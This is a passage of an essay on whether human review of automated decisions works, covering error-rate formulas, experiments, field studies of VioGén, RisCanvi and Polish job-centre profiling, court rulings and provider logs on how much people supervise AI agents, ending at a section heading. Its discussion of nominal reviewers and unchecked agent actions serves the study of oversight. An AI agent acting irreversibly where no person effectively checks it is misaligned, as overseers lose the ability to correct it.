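Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 30% of the errors but also overturns 3% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 decisions, the system makes 500 errors. The reviewer fixes 150 of them but wrongly overturns 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions, leaving 635 errors. Review therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 6.35%, because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as errors.

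Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). In this example, review would reduce errors if the catch rate (*c*) were above 57%, the rate of wrongful overturning (*f*) were below about 1.6%, or the system error rate (*e*) were above about 9.1%, with the other two values unchanged. The imagined benefits reviewer who caught 90 of 100 errors and changed 30 correct recommendations easily meets this condition, because she cuts total errors from 100 to 40.

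Few studies report both *c* and *f*, but Chanda and colleagues' counts give both, as does *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They spotted 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs.

| Reviewers | *c* | *f* | Review helps if the system's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 3% | 9% |
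| Doctors checking CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Experts checking video assessments (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 19% |

CORA's error rate was 12.5%, well under 24%, and the doctors' final rate was 17.4%. In the video study about a quarter of the assessments contained planted errors, so the experts' checks would have helped there. If the same experts checked a system that erred 5% of the time and acted on every suspicion, they would raise the error rate to about 12%. (In fact they often spotted an error without changing their own rating.)

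The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that a person reviews all of them, and that changing an output always makes a wrong one right or a right one wrong. The last assumption can fail when there are more than two options. With five possible benefit rates, for example, a reviewer could replace one wrong rate with another. The formula also holds *c* and *f* fixed while *e* changes, but a reviewer who sees one error a month may well stop looking for them, in which case reviewers would get worse as systems improve. Even if the reviewer's performance stays constant, a falling *e* can make review do more harm than good.

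The worked example also counts all errors equally. Review would become worthwhile if each of the system's errors did more than 1.9 times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces. This could easily be true when the system's errors are false findings of fraud and the reviewer's are small underpayments.

Finally, the formula compares review with the machine alone. Where nobody would let the machine decide alone, it is fairer to compare review with an unaided person, and by that standard CORA was a clear success. But unaided officials aren't a high standard. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of denials of American food assistance are incorrect.

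### Caseworkers, recruiters and bankers

That food assistance programme, SNAP, has rules so complicated that even people who work with them every week get them wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave a 45-question test on SNAP to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who advise applicants but don't decide claims. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

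Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% correct) scored 8 percentage points above the control group, and those with the most accurate (96–100%) scored 27 points above it. On easy questions, which the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Even with the best chatbots, caseworkers scored only 76%, so they rejected correct suggestions on roughly a fifth of the questions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It is *f* in the formula, and here it outweighed any benefit from catching the chatbots' rare mistakes.

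*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that directly addressed Articles 14 and 22. The participants were 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had actually performed at adding up numbers or repaying a loan. One group had no AI. A second had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

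Participants followed the generic AI as much as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against both women and Italians with the generic AI. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's bias still affected participants' decisions, but an inspector who saw how often they disagreed with the AI would probably have concluded that oversight was working.

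### Two older results and what came after

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 such cases, in which it was decided at random whether the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation based on it. Nobody can observe how a person held on bail would have behaved if released, but random assignment still allowed the researchers to estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without this information.

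Showing the judge the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But in this court, following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have meant imposing bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge disagreed with the recommendations in about 30% of cases without seeing them and in about a quarter after seeing them. These figures come from interim data.

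In a larger trial in Utah, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,855 first arrests, which judges there decide from paper files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the score. In 52.7% of cases decided without the score, they set cash bail where it would have recommended release. When judges saw the score, the share was 46.1%. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the weight given to needless bail, new crimes and the crimes that bail prevents. Imai and colleagues show that the preferred system changes with those weights, so an "error rate" here already includes a value judgement.

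The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one team's experiments, for example, an AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They were right about only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, below the 73% they would have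 reached by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Later evidence weakens the average result but leaves this pattern largely in place. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. In a 2024 language-model trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. Two further trials, from 2025 and 2026, found that AI improved doctors' performance, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

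### Conditions under which review works

Human review is most promising when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't. In Dane County, the judge held a hearing, while the score used only age and criminal history. Only doctors who had already reached the right answer resisted CORA's errors. This suggests that reviewers should record their own view before they see the machine's, though this takes time and doesn't help someone who would have been wrong anyway. People also defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

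Giving people more time to check AI decisions seems to help less than the benefits office's four-second approvals would suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts with and without time pressure. In both conditions, they gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, though their estimates were less accurate under time pressure. The effort needed to correct the AI may matter more. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An office adds such work when it requires a written justification only from officials who disagree with the software.

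Some evidence suggests that feedback helps people check AI decisions. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter also reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation. The Joint Research Centre's participants asked for feedback and for guidance on when to override the AI. Many offices would struggle to provide feedback because they don't see how the alternative would have turned out. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

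Requiring reviewers to give reasons will expose an official who has none, but it is less useful when the official's reasons come from the machine and are well written but wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues for procedures that force officials to use their own judgement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had to assess every citation before they gave a final answer, and many still changed a right answer to a wrong one.

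A hospital could also have doctors review only the answers that lack a supporting citation. The physicians who rated CORA's answers judged by majority that some had no such citation and that about a third of those were wrong, compared with 7% of the supported ones. Doctors would then review the answers with an error rate high enough to make checking worthwhile, but errors in supported answers, which they catch least often, would go through unreviewed.

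Walter proposes that the law require randomised trials of human oversight in the assessments that high-risk systems must pass before sale. Under this proposal, the law would not rely on human oversight for uses where people could not prevent the harm.

### Accountability and dignity

Some people defend human review for reasons other than accuracy. The first analysis of the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), notes that people still make many important decisions partly to preserve human agency and accountability. On this view, a claimant who loses her benefits is owed a decision by someone who can hear her out, explain the result and answer for it. The final-error formula leaves out these considerations, so even a very low catch rate would not refute this view.

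In the worked example, human review leads to 135 extra wrong decisions in every 10,000, and the people affected by them are claimants too. Respect for a person presumably includes getting her case right. Magesh and colleagues treat accuracy and timeliness as essential to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

The accountability defence also assumes that the official has considered the case, can explain the outcome and has the power to change it. An official who approves a recommendation without thinking about it adds little accountability beyond a name on the letter. Worse, if she could not have caught the error, holding her responsible shifts blame from those who chose the system to someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. Researchers could test these assumptions, but they would need to go beyond measuring accuracy and check whether officials can explain decisions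 to the people affected, or how often a complaint leads to a fresh look at the file.

Appeals might serve both aims. If people the system has treated wrongly appeal more often, contested cases contain more errors than average, and according to the formula, reviewers do the most good there. But many people with good grounds never appeal.

### From the experiment to the office

Magesh and colleagues built a language model to help unemployment insurance officials in Colorado draft questions for claimants and employers. Officials liked it, and the questions were substantially better than those in the agency's old files. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, officials without the model did just as well. Apparently people work more carefully in a trial than on an ordinary day, so an agency that had compared the tool only with its own records would have wrongly credited the software with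 the difference.

This probably makes experiments overstate how well reviewers perform. Participants in the Pakistan trial had no patients waiting to see them. Gosciak and colleagues found that 37% of their caseworkers failed an attention check, and kept them in the main results because divided attention is normal in that job. No participant faced a manager who dislikes disagreement. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

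Tests end before people form habits. Use of the caseworker chatbot tended to decline after it moved into a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Elsewhere, real use looks better than the experiments would predict. In a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its reports from those of doctors who did not. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* rightly treats this as evidence against copying, but doctors who don't copy a report may still miss its errors.

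Planted errors are also far more common than real ones. The doctors in Pakistan encountered them in half their cases, and the radiologists in 30% of the later mammograms. Reviewers may be more alert when errors are that frequent, or they may trust the system too much because they have had little time to learn its record.

The models also go out of date quickly. CORA's answers in the physician study came from Llama-4 Scout and the Pakistani recommendations came from GPT-4o, both well behind what a hospital could buy by late 2026. Gosciak and colleagues partly avoided this problem by setting the chatbot's accuracy themselves, so their results still apply to a chatbot that is 98% accurate. But they could not anticipate what kinds of mistakes a better model would make, and its remaining mistakes may be the hardest for people to notice.

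With AI agents, people have many steps to check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes how one person supervised a team of agents through three X-ray experiments. That person caught 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third, often by noticing that a result made no physical sense. Agents caught many of the others by reading code and logs. Nobody had planted these errors, so the percentages leave out any that both the person and the agents missed.

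## Field studies and case records of who really decides

Experiments test reviewers on cases that researchers have prepared. To learn what happens in a real police station, prison or job centre, researchers have to go there or obtain its records. Legal scholars have compared rules with practice in this way for more than a century. In 1910 the American jurist Roscoe Pound distinguished "law in books", the written rules, from "law in action", what officials and courts actually do. When a rule relies on human oversight, researchers need to find out who makes the decision. It may be the official, the software, or whoever configured the software or set the official's workload.

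No single method shows who really decides. A researcher who watches officials at work can see whether they read the file before or after they look at the software's score, which records rarely show. Angèle Christin did such fieldwork in American criminal courts and, in *Algorithms in practice* (2017), described legal professionals who reduced the effect of risk scores by dragging their feet, gaming the tools or criticising them openly. In interviews, officials can explain their reasons and fears, but they may describe the procedure they are supposed to follow instead of the one they use. A researcher can also use case files to compare the software's recommendation with the official's decision and reasons, but the files contain only what somebody chose to write down.

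Administrative data cover every case, so they can show rare events and changes over several years. But the entry "accepted" looks the same whether the official agreed with the software or never thought about it. Internal documents can show what designers and managers intended, which they may not volunteer in an interview, but outsiders usually see these documents only when a lawsuit forces the agency or company to hand them over.

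### Police officers and VioGén

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack a current or former partner again after she has reported him. A police officer fills in a form with 35 indicators. The software returns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", and the level determines what protection the police give the woman. Officers can raise the level but not lower it.

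Police officers seldom raise the VioGén risk score. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study in which officers left the score unchanged in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas, which audits algorithms, concluded that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. But the 95% must include some cases in which an officer thought the score was too high and could not lower it.

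The Star also reported that about 8% of the women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women killed (56%) had scored negligible or low, while those two levels made up 87% of active cases in 2021. The years don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the score carries some information about danger.

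Although 14% of the women rated low-risk were harmed again, their scores were not necessarily wrong, because some women at low risk will still be harmed. To judge the officers, a researcher would need the case files, since only they could show what the officers knew at the time and whether it should have led them to raise the risk level.

Spanish law also rests on a factual premise about human involvement. Since 2015 it has required public bodies to arrange supervision and auditing of their automated actions, but only if no human takes part. The requirement therefore doesn't cover VioGén, even though officers change few of its scores. Eticas wants the law to require independent audits of highly automated systems too. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after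 questions about its effectiveness.

### Prison staff and RisCanvi

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi, usually every six months, to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, break the terms of leave, harm himself or be violent inside. Its designers intended it for violent offenders, but the prison service extended it to all prisoners. By 2022 it affected about 7,713 people, according to Euronews (2024). Lawyers, psychologists, educators and social workers enter information on up to 43 risk factors, and a "validator" approves the result. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said that validators agreed with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases.

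Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, found a more complicated practice behind the number than its similarity to VioGén suggests. Between June and October 2022 she held 20 interviews with staff of two prisons, senior officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. RisCanvi's manual requires the specialists to rate the risk factors together, but all but one of the staff said that the validator does this alone, mostly because nobody has time to meet. The two validators in her sample rarely had direct contact with the prisoners they rated.

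Staff sometimes disagreed with the risk level the software produced. Senior officials told Alemán Aróstegui that the team should then change the level directly and give its reasons, but most staff said this rarely happened. One validator first looked for ratings she could revise so that the software would produce a different level. Two specialists described colleagues who worded the evidence to bring a rating down. Others left the level alone because they thought it mattered little. They could still recommend leave for a prisoner with a high score if they had a plan for managing the risk.

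So the 95% doesn't show that the algorithm decides who gets leave. The team may accept a score on paper and then disregard it. But the score also goes to prosecutors and judges, often as a row of letters without any explanation. The prosecutors said they could not ignore a high score that the team had not corrected. One judge reasoned that the score must deserve some weight because the team could have corrected it and hadn't. The prosecutors and the judge treated the missing correction as a considered judgement, but the team may have been short of time.

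A psychologist told Alemán Aróstegui that the team could neither explain nor challenge the scores, because it didn't know how the algorithm weighted the factors. An educator said that a high score makes the team hesitate, because if something goes wrong, everyone will ask why it ignored the warning. These pressures affect decisions even when the recorded risk level never changes, so an override rate can't measure them.

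### Caseworkers and a ministry in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work, while those in profile III could get hardly any. A caseworker entered answers to 16 questions, and the software added eight items already on record and proposed a profile. The caseworker made the final choice and had to justify it only if she disagreed with the software.

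*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. As in Catalonia, some adjusted the answers to get the result they wanted. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer's result as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to suit the individual. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work.

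The ministry kept the scoring method secret, so Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights group, took the ministry to court. The group had already studied statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people. In 2016 an administrative court confirmed that the formula was public information, and the ministry had to release it. Later the ministry voluntarily gave researchers its internal presentations and statistical reports, and the researchers interviewed 12 people who had worked on the software or the legislation.

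The statute required help "appropriate" to each person's needs, but these documents showed that the ministry had tuned the formula so that about 60% of unemployed people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the split to 15–70–15 and estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, "hundreds of thousands of people". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that nobody had statistically analysed what people in each profile needed.

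The ministry had therefore settled roughly how many people would qualify for help before any caseworker met a claimant. Neither a caseworker who conscientiously reviewed every profile nor a researcher sitting beside her would necessarily have learned this. Eticas found in published work by VioGén's designers that they, too, had set the boundaries between risk levels partly according to the resources available for protection. In both cases, human oversight of individual outputs does not affect the most consequential choice.

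Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year. The tribunal ruled on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation rather than the statute specified which personal data the tool would use. It did not need to decide whether caseworkers really made the decisions.

### Judges and insurance doctors in the United States

American judges have been much more willing to depart from a score. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail and made release without payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually moved back towards their old habits. A study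 that stopped after the first few months would have overestimated the law's effect.

Frequent disagreement can accompany bias, as it did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals in batches after software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive procedures that patients had already received, and that it sped up payments to doctors.

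The documents leave little doubt that the doctors did not decide these cases individually, but they don't show how many of the refusals were wrong, and a crude matching rule may be right most of the time.

At another insurer, UnitedHealth, managers pressed staff to follow an algorithm. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that a subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. These employees could in principle depart from the prediction, but anyone who often did would miss the target.

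### What an override rate can prove

A low override rate proves nothing by itself, but combined with the software's error rate it puts a ceiling on the catch rate. Write *r* for the override rate, and let *e*, *c* and *f* again stand for the error rate, the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overturning. Every override either corrects an error or changes a correct output, so

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

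The last term can't be negative. Therefore *ec* is at most *r*, and

*c* ≤ *r*/*e*

Suppose 8% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%. In 10,000 cases there are 800 errors and 100 overrides, so reviewers caught at most 100 errors, or 12.5%, and fewer if some overrides were mistakes. This calculation gives no useful limit when the override rate equals or exceeds the error rate, because the maximum is then 100% or more.

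An agency can calculate this without watching anyone work, but it needs an estimate of the error rate. Government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75–80%, according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*. If that means 20–25% of results are wrong, and validators change at most 5% of results, they catch no more than a quarter of the errors.

Older figures give a lower ceiling. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 official report gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77% (the share of reoffenders it had rated medium or high risk) and a specificity of 57% (the share of non-reoffenders it had rated low). A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 109 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The tool missed 25 of them and flagged 383 of the 891 who did not reoffend, so about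 41% of its classifications (408) were wrong. An override rate of 5% would correct at most 50 of those errors, which puts the ceiling on the catch rate at 12%.

Neither ceiling measures how well the validators did their job. The figures come from different years and versions of the tool, and the prison service has since adjusted the cut-off points. Nobody could have foreseen some of the errors at the time of assessment, since a man with every sign of high risk may still stay out of trouble. Calculating the bound also requires a count of every correction, but RisCanvi's validators made some by revising the inputs, and those never appear as overrides. Such hidden corrections also affect the Polish figure, and the bound can't be calculated for Poland at all because the ministry never determined what a correct profile would have been.

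### How courts look behind the signature

European courts have begun to ask similar questions in cases under Article 22 of the GDPR. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and that nobody had spoken to the drivers. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

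The lower court had asked whether people took part, while the appeal court required the company to prove that their involvement mattered. Who has to prove this matters a great deal, because a driver has no access to the reviewers, their instructions or their logs.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, makes automated decisions about loan applicants. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the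 bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything.

The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before it draws strongly on it. The relevant evidence is the share of poor scores that end in refusal, which may differ greatly from the overall override rate. By this test VioGén looks closer to SCHUFA than RisCanvi does, because its levels set the protection that police provide, while Catalan prison teams told Alemán Aróstegui that they recommend leave for some high-risk prisoners. (Police and prisons mostly come under a separate EU directive, which also refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.)

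A later ruling may make such evidence easier to get. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria involving someone who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

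American litigants have used contract law to get at similar facts. Also in February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth to continue because the company's policy documents said that clinical staff or physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if accurate, that figure isn't the software's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

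Courts can compel evidence that no researcher could get, but they examine one dispute at a time, usually years after the decision. The Uber ruling covers only what one team failed to prove about a few drivers, so it doesn't show how companies in general review deactivations.

### Humanwashing

If a rule exempts decisions in which a person takes part, an organisation can gain the exemption by appointing one. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing. They use the title word for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human without saying what the human does. They point to the GDPR's use of "solely" and to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a person played a role. This gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying more.

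An imaginary agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year would need about 16,700 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time staff, to review each one for ten minutes. At four seconds each, one person could finish in under three weeks. Unless somebody checks, both arrangements earn the same exemption, so the agency has an incentive to keep its reviews short.

The exemption can also weaken a challenge by the person affected. AlgorithmWatch reported that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi score, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. The Spanish law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 has "a big hole" for such cases. In his study of oversight policies, Green argued more broadly that these policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm.

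The SCHUFA and Uber rulings weaken this argument because they make a nominal reviewer less valuable, at least to organisations that expect to be sued. The field studies also provide little evidence about motive. Spanish police officers and Catalan prison staff were making these decisions before the software arrived, so nobody added them to evade a rule. But the incentive doesn't depend on bad faith, because an agency whose officers gradually stop questioning a score stays exempt without doing anything.

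Wilson and colleagues advise readers to suspect humanwashing wherever the human has no evident effect on decisions. This is a sensible reason to investigate, but as a test it has the same weakness as a low override rate, and it would also pass a reviewer who changes many outputs for bad reasons.

### Auditing the reviewers

Several proposals would have agencies or regulators regularly check the people who review AI output. Wilson and colleagues plan to survey how often people override AI and to observe their work over the long term. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls for agencies to monitor over-reliance after a system goes into use and to test whether staff with long exposure to the system still notice its failures. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that American courts defer to agencies on AI only if the agencies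 have audited their tools against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to cooperate.

The cases above suggest what such an audit should examine:

- the spread of review times, because an average of five minutes can conceal thousands of four-second approvals;
- changes to the inputs after the software has shown a result, which would have exposed the hidden corrections in Catalonia and Poland;
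- the direction of overrides, and how they vary with the reviewer, her workload and the group to which the affected person belongs;
- a random sample of accepted outputs, which a second reviewer decides without seeing the software's recommendation.

The sample matters most because it lets us estimate the error rate and, with it, the upper limit on the catch rate. It is also the most expensive part, and the second reviewer may be wrong too.

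Review times and override rates are more useful for deciding when to inspect case files than as targets. If a regulator required staff to spend at least two minutes on each case and override at least 5% of outputs, they could comply by leaving files open while they did something else and by changing correct outputs.

### Limits of field evidence

Access is the greatest obstacle to such studies. Eticas asked Spain's interior ministry for information on VioGén in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress intervened. It offered a free, confidential audit, which never took place. Eticas then spent seven months studying the system from outside with a group of domestic violence survivors, using interviews and a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. Most other studies of VioGén came from people who had helped develop it or had ties to the ministry or the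 police.

The samples are often small. Alemán Aróstegui spoke to staff in two prisons and found most of her interviewees through her own contacts, so she doesn't claim they represent the whole prison system. Her interviews show that certain practices exist but not how common they are. People may also follow the manual more closely when a researcher is watching. This makes her validators' admissions that they breached procedure more convincing, since people have little reason to make up such breaches.

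Even with good administrative data, it is hard to tell what caused a change. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, note that researchers studying real adoption struggle to separate a tool's effect from those of other changes happening at the same time. Their experiment with a version of RisCanvi avoided that problem, but its participants did not face the consequences of a wrong prediction.

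Publication is also slow. The detailed account of Poland's formula appeared six years after the government abandoned it, and in 2022 Eticas still had to rely on an override rate from 2014. All the tools in these cases are scoring formulas or fairly simple prediction and matching software. Research on how courts and agencies routinely use language models has barely begun, and the closest evidence comes from trials such as those in Colorado and Los Angeles. Researchers will first have to decide what counts as an override when an official edits a model's draft, since she may rewrite every sentence and still leave a false statement of fact in place.

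They will also have to choose which uses of AI to examine. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

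## Usage logs and surveys

The US inventory lists the uses of AI that agencies know about and report. Companies that run AI models have a fuller record, because every request passes through their computers. Their logs can show how often people check what an AI system does across millions of cases. Surveys cost less and reach firms whose logs outsiders can't see, but the answers depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit.

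### How providers study conversations they don't read

People type medical details and trade secrets into AI systems, so a provider can't decently have its staff read a million conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a model read them instead. Its study of AI agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), worked roughly like this:

1. Researchers drew a sample of records. A record could be a whole session or a single tool call, in which an agent runs a program, edits a file or sends a message.
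2. A model read each record with its context and answered fixed questions, such as whether a person was involved.
3. Software grouped similar records and dropped any group that came from too few customers.
4. Researchers saw totals and a description of each group, and checked some of the model's answers against internal data.

The last step is the hardest. A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), compared the model's labels with automatic records of each session. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code, the records showed code changes. But no automatic record shows whether a person really reviewed something, which is what a regulator would most want to know. The third step also hides any use that only a few customers have found, however dangerous.

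Regulators have no equivalent data. The provider holds the logs, and a benefits office that buys an agent from a software firm may hold only the records of its own part. Anthropic can't always put together a full record either, since it has no reliable way to link its business customers' separate requests into one session. It notes that its data exist only because it chose to build the tools to collect them. An authority with investigative powers can demand records, but it has to know what to look for, and once it holds the conversations it has to deal with the privacy problem itself. The AI Act's logging duties will cover only high-risk systems, once those rules apply. A regulator could instead write the questions for the second step and receive only the totals, though it would need some way to check that the provider had run them properly.

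### Anthropic's autonomy study

The February 2026 study used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the company's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. Researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API covers thousands of customers, but researchers could examine only isolated tool calls, of which they sampled 998,481.

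| Measure | Less experience or simpler task | More experience or harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (such as editing a line of code) | 67% (such as writing a compiler) |

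A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

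In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Of the actions, 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is about 8,000 in a sample of a million. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The riskier groups of actions included retrieving patients' medical records and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though the researchers couldn't tell which of these were real and which were tests.

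The 73% figure is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked the model's labels by hand, "no human involved" was nearly always right, but "involved" was sometimes wrong, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that someone had written earlier. If one in ten of the "involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66%, and if one in four were wrong, it would be about 55%. "Involved" is also a weak standard, since it would include the official with the four-second approvals.

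Sampling by tool call also overrepresents agents that make many calls. An agent that edits a program through 200 tool calls counts 200 times as much as an agent that sends a refusal letter in one call. A regulator who wants to know how many claimants received a decision that nobody checked needs to count letters instead.

### Less oversight or a different kind

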